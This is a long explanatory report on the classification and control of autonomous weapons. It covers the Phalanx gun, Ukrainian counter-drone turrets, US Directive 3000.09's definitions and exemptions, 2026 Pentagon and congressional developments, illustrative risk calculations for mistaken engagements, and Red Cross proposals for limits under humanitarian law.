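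The danger from stray bullets is easier to establish. РБК-Україна's *У Києві працюють понад 12 турелей Sky Sentinel* reports that the turrets fire ordinary machine-gun cartridges. Such bullets can travel more than 6 kilometres and normally don't self-destruct, so the turrets lack the safeguard the US Army added to its gun in Iraq. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) quotes a reserve officer who describes "shrapnel clouds" and blames most of the danger on falling wreckage. His description fits guns with exploding shells better than a Browning machine gun. Carmine Sky's representative warned that a bullet can hit anyone, so people must take shelter when the turrets are working.

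The company put a 4-kilowatt laser called Blysk on duty in early November 2026, partly because it considers lasers safer for people nearby. A laser fires no bullets, but a drone it shoots down can still hurt people when it falls. In its first few days, which were mostly cloudy, Blysk didn't shoot anything down.

### The Pentagon's November 2026 guidance

The US military also wants to field counter-drone weapons faster, after a rise in unauthorised drone flights over its bases. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 5 November from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

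The memo keeps legal reviews but sends them to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. That review may still be required, since the correction removed other references to that official too.

Vincent's account covers how the Pentagon approves and fields these weapons, but not how they may select targets or whether a person must confirm a shot. The reporting rule could still affect both. An official who refuses a weapon because its recognition software needs more testing has to file a report, but Vincent describes no such requirement for an official who approves one too early. Delay is dangerous when drones are already flying over a base, but so is a gun that fires at the wrong drone.

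## What does US policy mean by "semi-autonomous" and a "selected target group"?

The US military's rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive classifies a weapon mainly by whether a person selects its targets, so Phalanx is semi-autonomous in manual mode and autonomous in automatic mode. The classification matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before anyone may develop them, though Phalanx fits an exemption.

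### The definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, has three main categories:

- **Autonomous weapon system:** once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
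- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The directive's glossary explicitly counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous, so supervised weapons are one kind of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats them as a separate category and equates "autonomous" with having the human out of the loop, which is closer to everyday usage.

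US policy defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do. A weapon could fit both definitions if it can select targets but its users never intend it to. None of the definitions mentions artificial intelligence, so a weapon can be autonomous whether it uses fixed rules, as Phalanx does, or machine learning.

### Where Phalanx fits

The directive doesn't name Phalanx, so its classification has to be inferred from how it works.

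In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator decides. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, and decide when to fire at a selected one, as long as an operator decides which targets to select. Manual mode therefore counts as semi-autonomous even when the operator has one second to decide and simply trusts the computer. Hawley wouldn't call that positive human control, but the directive's definition doesn't depend on how well the operator decides.

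The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 revision defines it as identifying a target for engagement, which makes it slightly less clear whether Phalanx's manual mode is semi-autonomous. When Phalanx shows "recommend fire", its computer has arguably identified a target for engagement. Manual mode probably still qualifies, because only the operator can determine that the gun will engage the target.

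In automatic mode, nobody selects the particular missile that the gun fires at, so Phalanx is an autonomous weapon. Its hold-fire control makes it an operator-supervised one, though there is some doubt about this because a burst can end before the operator reacts. If the gun is firing at a friendly jet, the operator may be unable to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Officials would almost certainly accept the control anyway, since the definition of operator-supervised concerns what a weapon's designers provided. If they rejected it, Phalanx would lose its exemption from senior review.

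The directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs that review. "Semi-autonomous" therefore accurately describes Phalanx in manual mode but not the weapon as a whole.

### The exemption for local defence

Senior officials review a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

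An autonomous weapon can skip this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The directive doesn't define "time-critical" or "saturation". Presumably a time-critical attack is too fast for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack has too many attackers for people to handle one by one. An anti-ship missile close to its target is clearly a time-critical attack. Phalanx meets all four conditions at sea, and the land version meets them when it shoots down mortar shells over a base.

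The exemption doesn't cover a gun that selects people as targets, such as an automatic sentry gun that fires at intruders. But it does seem to cover a gun that selects equipment with people inside, because a crewed aircraft is still equipment. The exclusion of human targets therefore gives little protection to a pilot whose jet meets the threat criteria.

Phalanx entered service 32 years before the first directive, so the exemption matters mainly for upgrades. A modified autonomous weapon that has never had a senior review normally needs one, but a modified Phalanx doesn't if its purpose is still local defence. A commander who wanted to use the gun in automatic mode against troops on a beach would need specific approval.

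An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, trained operators, understandable controls and a legal review. The 2023 text also requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that officials document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

However, the exemption covers systems that use machine learning as well as those that follow fixed rules. If the US Army bought a turret like Sky Sentinel with an automatic mode, it could qualify on the same terms as Phalanx. Testers would have to check its software, but the three senior officials wouldn't have to consider how often it mistakes a bird or a friendly drone for a target.

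Some officers have thought the rules much stricter than they are. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS, that no such requirement existed. The policy allowed the kind of autonomy that Pelini thought it banned and exempted it from senior review.

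### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the supervised category | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised; an operator is still a person |
| Targets under the local-defence exemption | Anything except humans | Materiel only |
| What exempt weapons may defend | Crewed bases, and crewed platforms from on board | Also covers networked defence, and deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
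| Specific target group | Used but not defined | Defined; excludes general classes and types |
| Uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon loses contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits that an engagement must respect | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Waiver of senior review for urgent need | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception, though a separate duty to carry out legal reviews remains |

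Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) quotes him as saying that one aim was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive the same way.

He was right about a Phalanx that defends its own ship, because both versions exempt it. The revision matters more for other uses. The 2012 exemption covered the "onboard" defence of a crewed ship, which describes a gun protecting the ship that carries it. The 2023 exemption adds networked defence, so it more clearly covers an escort's gun protecting a carrier.

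The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is broader in that it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. The directive therefore sets a looser condition for protecting a drone boat than for protecting a crewed ship, although a mistaken shot could kill a friendly pilot in either case. An operator must still supervise the weapon, and it may select only materiel targets.

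The missing rule on lost communications may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to select new targets whenever it lost contact wouldn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous anyway. But the old rule required designers to plan for that failure, and now they have to infer the requirement from the definition.

### A particular formation, not a type of tank

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" without a person choosing each member of it. The 2023 text defines the term as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. The definition excludes general classes of target and specific types, such as one model of tank.

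Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds ten enemy tanks on a road. An operator can select those ten as a group and let the weapons choose which tank each one hits. If the operator instead orders the weapons to attack any tank of the same model, that order describes a target class, which may include tanks that nobody knows about. The 2012 text could be read to treat "all tanks of this model" as a specific group, but the 2023 definition rules out that reading.

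In automatic mode, Phalanx engages a class of targets, which is anything that meets its threat criteria. This would be true even if a crew could set the speed limits so precisely that only one model of missile qualified, because a model of missile is still a type of target.

A captain might know exactly what is coming, though. Suppose a destroyer's radar shows four missiles 30 kilometres away with nothing else in the sky, and the captain orders automatic mode to stop them. The captain has a discrete group in mind, and the gun will probably fire only at those missiles. But automatic mode doesn't limit the gun to them. If a friendly jet arrives a minute later and meets the gun's criteria, the gun will fire at it too.

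### Selecting a target by choosing a place and time

The directive allows a similarly loose connection for some homing missiles. Many homing missiles can't detect their target at launch. The missile flies towards the target's expected position, switches on its seeker (the sensor in its nose) and homes in on what it detects there. Engineers call this "lock-on after launch".

Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximise the chance that only targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator does this by choosing when and where to fire the missile, which direction to send it and when the seeker switches on.

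The flight time largely determines how well this works. Suppose an operator fires at a warship 60 kilometres away, the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and nobody updates it on the way. The flight takes 200 seconds. A warship moving at 15 metres a second could be up to 3 kilometres from its last known position by then, so the seeker has to search a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres:

area = π × 3² ≈ 28 square kilometres

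If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres (an invented figure), the circle contains 0.28 of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is:

1 − e^−0.28 ≈ 24 percent

From 20 kilometres away, the flight takes 67 seconds and the search radius is 1 kilometre. The chance falls to about 3 percent because tripling the flight time makes the area to search nine times larger.

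The directive sets no minimum for this probability. In the open ocean, good procedures can make it very likely that only the intended ship is in view. In a crowded strait, even the best available procedure may leave several ships in view, and the missile's software then has to select one. The operator has still maximised the probability, as the definition requires, even though it isn't high.

| Weapon | What the operator chooses | Category |
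|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in manual mode | Whether to fire at each contact | Semi-autonomous |
| Homing missile fired at a flotilla | The flotilla, and a place and time for the search | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The mode and the speed limits | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy in autonomous mode | An area to search and a library of radar signals | Autonomous |

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that, according to CSIS, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting to detect and attack an enemy radar. Its operator may not know whether there is a radar in the area. The homing missile also searches for something that matches a description, but its operator starts from a particular target that somebody has seen, and the missile's search is much shorter.

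### The tanks that scatter

A group that an operator has selected may no longer be together when the weapons arrive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. May the drones search the area for them one by one?

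At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could have travelled 10 kilometres in any direction, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the swarm had arrived after 2 minutes, the circle would have been about 3 square kilometres.

The larger circle may also contain tanks from other units. Suppose it holds the ten original tanks and five more of the same model, and the drones are equally likely to find any of them. One attack in three would then hit a tank that nobody selected. Closer inspection wouldn't prevent this, because a tank from the original formation looks like any other tank of its model. The drones can only search for "this model of tank, in this area", which isn't a specific target group under the 2023 definition.

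Just Security concludes that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original selection. If the drones then broke the laws of war, it would also be unclear how far the commander who approved the attack was responsible. The article asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly bound a target group must be.

The existing text partly answers this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If the commander meant the tanks on that road, the drones should request a new decision when they find the road empty. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank as it left the formation, the selection arguably still holds, because somebody knows which tanks were in the formation.

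But a commander could intend from the start that the drones hunt any tank within 10 kilometres for the next hour. The swarm would then be an autonomous weapon, because it would be engaging a target class within the intended time and area. It would need a senior review, because hunting tanks isn't local defence. The other five tanks might be lawful targets, but the review matters because the area could also hold friendly or captured tanks, or tanks parked next to civilians.

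### What the critics say, and the replies

The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, objected to the semi-autonomous category itself. He argued that a missile that searches for a ship and decides which of the objects it detects is the right one has selected its target, whatever its operator intended. Calling it semi-autonomous lets the military develop most of the technology of an autonomous weapon without the senior review.

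The calculation for the homing missile partly supports Gubrud's objection. When the seeker has four ships in view, the software makes the choice that matters, yet the missile is still classed as semi-autonomous. His objection doesn't hold when only one ship is in view, because the operator has in effect chosen it. The 2023 definition partly addresses the objection by excluding target classes, but it left the rule about the seeker's view almost unchanged.

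Intention is also easy to change. Just Security cites the American defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril markets them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage. Such a weapon may be semi-autonomous only because of a setting or an instruction. Phalanx's crew can likewise switch it between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the directive counts it as autonomous from the start because the Navy intends to use both.

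Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticises the directive for not banning any of them. The directive lets the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets if senior officials approve, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Human Rights Watch accepts that the exemption for local defence against materiel targets may be legitimate, so it has little objection to how the policy treats Phalanx.

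It also objects to several changes of wording. For example, the 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the 2023 text requires measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new requirement is weaker but probably more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle.

The new text also drops a phrase about "loss of control" to unauthorised parties. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the word "control" had caused confusion about how it differed from "judgment". The change seems to make little practical difference, because the text still requires weapons to be protected against interference by unauthorised parties.

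The new definition of an "unintended engagement" is a more serious problem. In 2012, the term meant force resulting in damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. In 2023, it became force used against such people or objects. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition, but Human Rights Watch thinks the new wording is narrower.

The 1989 accident in which USS El Paso's Phalanx fired at a practice drone and hit USS Iwo Jima supports Human Rights Watch's argument. The hit was plainly unintended damage under the 2012 wording. Under the 2023 wording, the gun fired at the right object, so the accident would count only if someone judged that it caused an unacceptable level of collateral damage, a criterion that both versions include.

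The critics' broadest complaint is that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" in its central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. People must judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control each shot manually. This suits Phalanx, because its crew's early decisions are usually the most effective. However, the flexibility also means that an outsider can hardly show that any particular level of judgement is too low.

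Both sides cite the fact that the senior review had not been used. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had even tried to put a weapon through it, and took this as perhaps the strongest evidence of how demanding the review was. It could equally mean that the exemptions and the semi-autonomous category covered everything the military wanted to build. When campaigners asked again in 2023, the official declined to discuss individual weapons, so we can't tell from public evidence which explanation is right.

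### The policy in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It isn't classified, but the Pentagon didn't publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future wars and enemies' progress with AI.

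Phalanx crews already work this way, but against missiles in the last seconds of an attack. Targeting doctrine also covers deliberate strikes, where people often have much more time and the targets are harder to identify. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Defense Department official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and Phalanx in automatic mode has long been a counterexample, unless the decision to switch the gun to automatic counts as being in the loop.

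On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't specify what the new definitions should be.

The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December 2026 no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they could know of an update before the public does.

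CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 proposal for the update, would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Some ships already have a similar system, the Ship Self-Defense System, which can fire the ship's weapons in its automatic mode. A review of the gun alone could therefore miss the system that selects the targets.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its draft of the annual defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. The draft would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specify what weapons must provide:

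- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for the operator to monitor the weapon
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

Phalanx already has an operator, a hold-fire control and a manual mode. The draft's record-keeping would be more useful, because there is no complete public record of what the computer did when the Jarrett fired at chaff or in the Patriot losses. The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses, which could include cases where an operator's hold-fire order prevented an accident. Such cases are missing from the public record of Phalanx. The supervision requirement, if read strictly, would go further than the directive, because a drone like the Harpy couldn't comply once it was out of contact.

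The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising the directive. Congress had apparently not settled the final bill by early December, and the committee's text may change.

Written requirements also depend on people to carry them out. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten positions. The ten projects included both decision aids and systems that identify targets, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't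 show how many weapons break the directive. The answers about monitoring are still relevant, because senior reviewers are supposed to verify that monitoring is in place before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The target date for setting it up is 1 October 2027, and the command's planners will test a faster way of buying and fielding such systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Unless the directive changes, officials will have to decide for each new weapon whether it attacks targets that a person selected, defends against an attack under the exemption, or needs the full review.

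## How much control do limits on targets give?

People can limit what kind of target an automatic weapon may engage, where and for how long it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out. They set these limits before the weapon fires, so the limits don't depend on anyone reacting within seconds. How well the limits work depends heavily on how many harmless objects are nearby.

### The setting and the veto

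A simple formula shows why:

expected wrong engagements = rate at which harmless objects meet the criteria × hours active × chance that nobody stops the weapon

Suppose a ship is alone in the open ocean, where a harmless object comes within range and meets the threat criteria once every 100 hours. The crew leaves the gun in automatic mode for 100 hours, and the operator fails to stop one wrong engagement in ten. These numbers are invented.

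0.01 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.1

Now put the same gun and operator beside a carrier with busy flight operations, where five friendly aircraft an hour meet the criteria, and leave the gun in automatic mode for only two hours:

5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1

The expected number of wrong engagements is ten times higher, although the gun is active for a fiftieth of the time. Changing the operator's performance gives two more cases.

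| Setting | Harmless objects per hour | Hours | Chance that nobody stops the gun | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, supervised | 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Open ocean, unsupervised | 0.01 | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| Beside a carrier, supervised | 5 | 2 | 10% | 1 |
| Beside a carrier, near-perfect supervisor | 5 | 2 | 1% | 0.1 |

With these numbers, an unsupervised gun in an empty ocean does no worse than a gun with a good supervisor beside a carrier. For the gun beside the carrier to be as safe as a supervised gun in the empty ocean, its operator would have to catch 99 wrong engagements in 100 instead of 90. It would probably be easier to switch the gun to manual while aircraft are landing.

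The formula gives an average number of wrong engagements. If they happen independently, an average of 1 means a 63 percent chance of at least one, and an average of 0.1 means a chance of about 10 percent. A crew that had just shot down a friendly jet would presumably switch the gun out of automatic mode, so the formula overstates how many more wrong engagements would follow.

The inputs also affect one another. An operator beside a carrier knows that friendly aircraft are nearby, which should help, but has to judge five of them an hour with only seconds for each. If that raised the chance of missing an error to 30 percent, the expected number would be 3.

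The veto still matters because it removes nine out of ten errors in both settings. It matters most when the crew can't change anything else, such as when an escort has to stay beside the carrier during an attack.

### Kind of target

Phalanx limits the kind of target through its threat criteria, including the speeds that the operator sets. Suppose nine in ten of the aircraft near the carrier fly slower than 250 metres a second. Raising the minimum speed to 250 cuts the rate from 5 an hour to 0.5 and the expected number of wrong engagements from 1 to 0.1. Making the operator ten times more reliable would reduce wrong engagements by the same amount, but with the higher minimum speed the gun will no longer engage slow drones.

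Drones sent to find a formation of enemy tanks might be limited to attacking one model of tank. If the recognition software works, this limit excludes buses and tractors, but not tanks of the same model that belong to another unit or that friendly troops have captured.

The weapon measures a proxy for what the commander cares about. A captain may order the crew to use Phalanx only against missiles, but a descending airliner can still meet the computer's criteria for a target. A limit in an order therefore protects people only as far as the weapon's sensors and software can apply it.

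### Area

Phalanx has a built-in limit on area because its range is short. With a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, it covers about 7 square kilometres:

π × 1.49² ≈ 7

A drone that may search up to 10 kilometres from a chosen point covers about 314 square kilometres, 45 times as much. If harmless objects were equally common in both areas, the drone would have 45 times as many within its limits at any moment.

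The area a shipboard Phalanx covers moves with the ship. A ship moving at about 20 knots (10 metres a second) travels 3,600 kilometres in 100 hours. An order to use automatic mode may make sense in mid-ocean and still be in force when the ship nears a coastal airport. A useful area limit would have to be set relative to something other than the ship, such as a minimum distance from an aircraft carrier's approach route. The land version stays in one place, so its crew can learn the local air traffic.

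Area is probably the strongest limit on a weapon sent to search for targets, because the commander can choose a place with no known civilians and few friendly troops. But target tanks can leave a small area more easily, and if the commander enlarges it to find them again, the search will also cover everything else in the added area.

### Duration

Halving the time Phalanx spends in automatic mode halves the expected number of wrong engagements, if the traffic stays the same. Time can matter more for a weapon that searches for targets, because the information behind its orders gets older as the weapon covers more ground.

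Suppose a drone searches 20 square kilometres an hour, in country with one harmless lookalike per 50 square kilometres. It finds 0.4 of them an hour. If it is out of radio contact, nobody can stop it, so the last term of the formula is 1. A two-hour and a half-hour search give:

0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8

0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

This understates the benefit of the shorter search if friendly troops are advancing into the area, because the number of lookalikes then rises too.

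A time limit on a defensive gun can endanger the ship. If automatic mode expired after ten minutes and nobody noticed, the ship could be as exposed as USS Stark was in 1987, when its gun was in standby. The control panel would have to warn the crew in time to renew the order.

### Number of engagements

A cap on engagements works even if the other limits fail. Phalanx's magazine acts as such a cap because it holds only enough rounds for about fifteen bursts of 100. A much lower cap would defeat the gun's purpose, because a ship under attack by four missiles needs at least four engagements. A wrong engagement would also count toward the cap.

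A drone that explodes on its first target is capped at one strike. The chance that it meets at least one lookalike is 1 − e^−0.8, or about 55 percent, in the two-hour search and about 18 percent in the half-hour search.

Suppose the commander launches 20 such drones, each with its own area to search. If none found an enemy tank first, they would hit about 11 wrong targets in two hours, or between 3 and 4 in half an hour. Some would find one, so the real numbers would be lower. Even so, a cap of one target per drone does little to limit the attack as a whole. To limit it, the commander would have to launch fewer drones, or launch them in small groups and check the results before sending more.

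### The damage possible before anyone can step in

An expected number doesn't show how bad a single failure could be. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre defines risk as both the probability of a failure and the damage it could do before a human can correct it. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons.

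He calls the second part "damage potential". It depends on how destructive the weapon is and what it aims at, how long people need to intervene, how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it has, and how far it reaches.

Phalanx acts so fast that people may intervene too late to save the first target it attacks by mistake. But its magazine holds only about 21 seconds of continuous fire, and its rounds travel a few kilometres at most. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand what is going wrong could still stop it with about half the ammunition left, and perhaps save a second aircraft. Scharre similarly argues that supervisors in general often notice a failure only after it has happened, so their main value is in limiting the damage.

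He also warns that speed can make supervision worthless. For example, he writes that letting an inattentive person grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed is "merely the illusion of control".

Scharre compares four weapons for attacking enemy radars. The HARM is a homing missile and the Harpy searches a wide area for radars; both are single-use. The other two are hypothetical drones that return to base and can attack repeatedly, and one of them needs a person to approve each target. A HARM or a Harpy can attack only one wrong target, but a reusable drone that needs no approval could, in the worst case, attack wrong targets until it ran out of weapons.

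Many weapons may also share the same software flaw. Suppose ten weapons each have a 1 percent chance of one wrong engagement. The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.1 whether or not the failures are independent. With independent failures, the chance of two or more wrong engagements is about 0.4 percent, but if a shared flaw makes all ten weapons fail together, there is a 1 percent chance of ten at once.

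Scharre's argument also shows that limits on time, ammunition and the number of weapons in use help against surprises, because they reduce the damage whatever the cause. A commander can't set an area limit to avoid a danger that nobody knows about. For example, Scharre reports that when American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all the computer systems on eight of them shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, a problem testers hadn't found.

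Scharre's comparison is with a weapon that waits for a person to approve each engagement, which he considers a natural fail-safe. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 weaken this argument, because people who trust the computer can approve its mistakes. Scharre does add that the person must have enough information for approval to be more than a formality. His argument is stronger for repeated errors, since an operator who wrongly approved the first shot can refuse the next one after seeing the result. Even then, errors can recur, as when Patriot crews shot down a second friendly aircraft ten days after the first.

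### The duties of distinction and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) lists the main duties of parties to a conflict, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

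The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of precaution, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts the basic rule of distinction as binding on all countries.

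The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary in offence or in defence, so these duties also apply to a ship's crew when Phalanx fires at a missile. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. When a missile is five seconds away, an operator can verify almost nothing, so the crew has to take most of its precautions earlier. A commander who sends drones on a 20-minute flight can usually do much more, such as having someone look at the area again just before the drones arrive.

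The principle of distinction protects civilians, such as those on an airliner, but it doesn't protect a friendly fighter from being shot down by mistake. Nearly all the known Phalanx accidents endangered friendly forces, so they provide little evidence about how well an automatic weapon can avoid civilians.

### What limits on targets can't do

A soldier who surrenders is immediately protected from attack. In November 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported the Red Cross's position that this change can happen within seconds, and that recognising it may require understanding a gesture in context. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to a small reconnaissance drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin. This worked because people were watching the drone's camera feed.

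Limiting a weapon to equipment helps less than it seems to when there are people in or beside the equipment. This is a serious problem for drones that hunt tanks, because a tank still fits the target description after its crew has stopped it and climbed out with a white flag. It matters little for most of what Phalanx shoots at, since a missile has no crew to surrender.

A description of the target doesn't cover what is around it. A tank beside a full apartment block can fit the same description as one in an empty field, but an attack on it could kill many more civilians. Somebody has to weigh that harm against the military advantage, and both can change while the weapon is in the air. Limiting the area where the weapon can attack helps if civilians have left, but it doesn't show whether any have come back.

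A target description can stop being accurate after a commander approves it. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians. If the commander approves the description while soldiers are using the bus and the weapon finds it after they have stopped, the bus is no longer a lawful target, although it looks exactly the same.

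Limits also don't determine who is responsible for a mistake. When USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff and hit USS Missouri, one could blame the officers who left the gun in automatic mode, the engineers who wrote its speed test, or the lack of coordination between the two crews. Clear limits would make part of the inquiry easier. If a weapon with a one-hour limit fires in the second hour, it has malfunctioned or someone has broken the order. But if it fires at the wrong object within its limits, investigators still have to judge whether the commander was reasonable to accept that risk.

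### The Red Cross's proposals

In 2021, the ICRC asked governments to agree on new, binding rules for autonomous weapons. It recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
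- on duration, area and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and machines work together, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

"Scale" can include the number of engagements, so the list covers all four limits. The restriction on situations goes further by dealing directly with the first term of the formula, the rate at which harmless objects meet the criteria.

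An object is military "by nature" if it is made for war, like a missile, a tank or a warship. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, as the bus did. The ICRC argues that a weapon limited to objects that are military by nature is much less likely to hit something that has become civilian since the commander approved the attack.

Phalanx would probably satisfy most of these recommendations when it defends a warship in the open sea. Its intended targets are military by nature, it doesn't search for people, it works in a small area, and an operator can stop it. The recommendations would be harder to satisfy near a busy airport, where civilians are present and Phalanx's criteria don't exclude them. The land version defends bases that may be next to a town, so a strict rule against use near civilians could forbid a weapon that protects people from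 mortar fire.

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that target people partly on legal grounds. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC writes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups or criminals could use such weapons if anyone develops them. It proposes an explicit ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

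### The draft text in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus.

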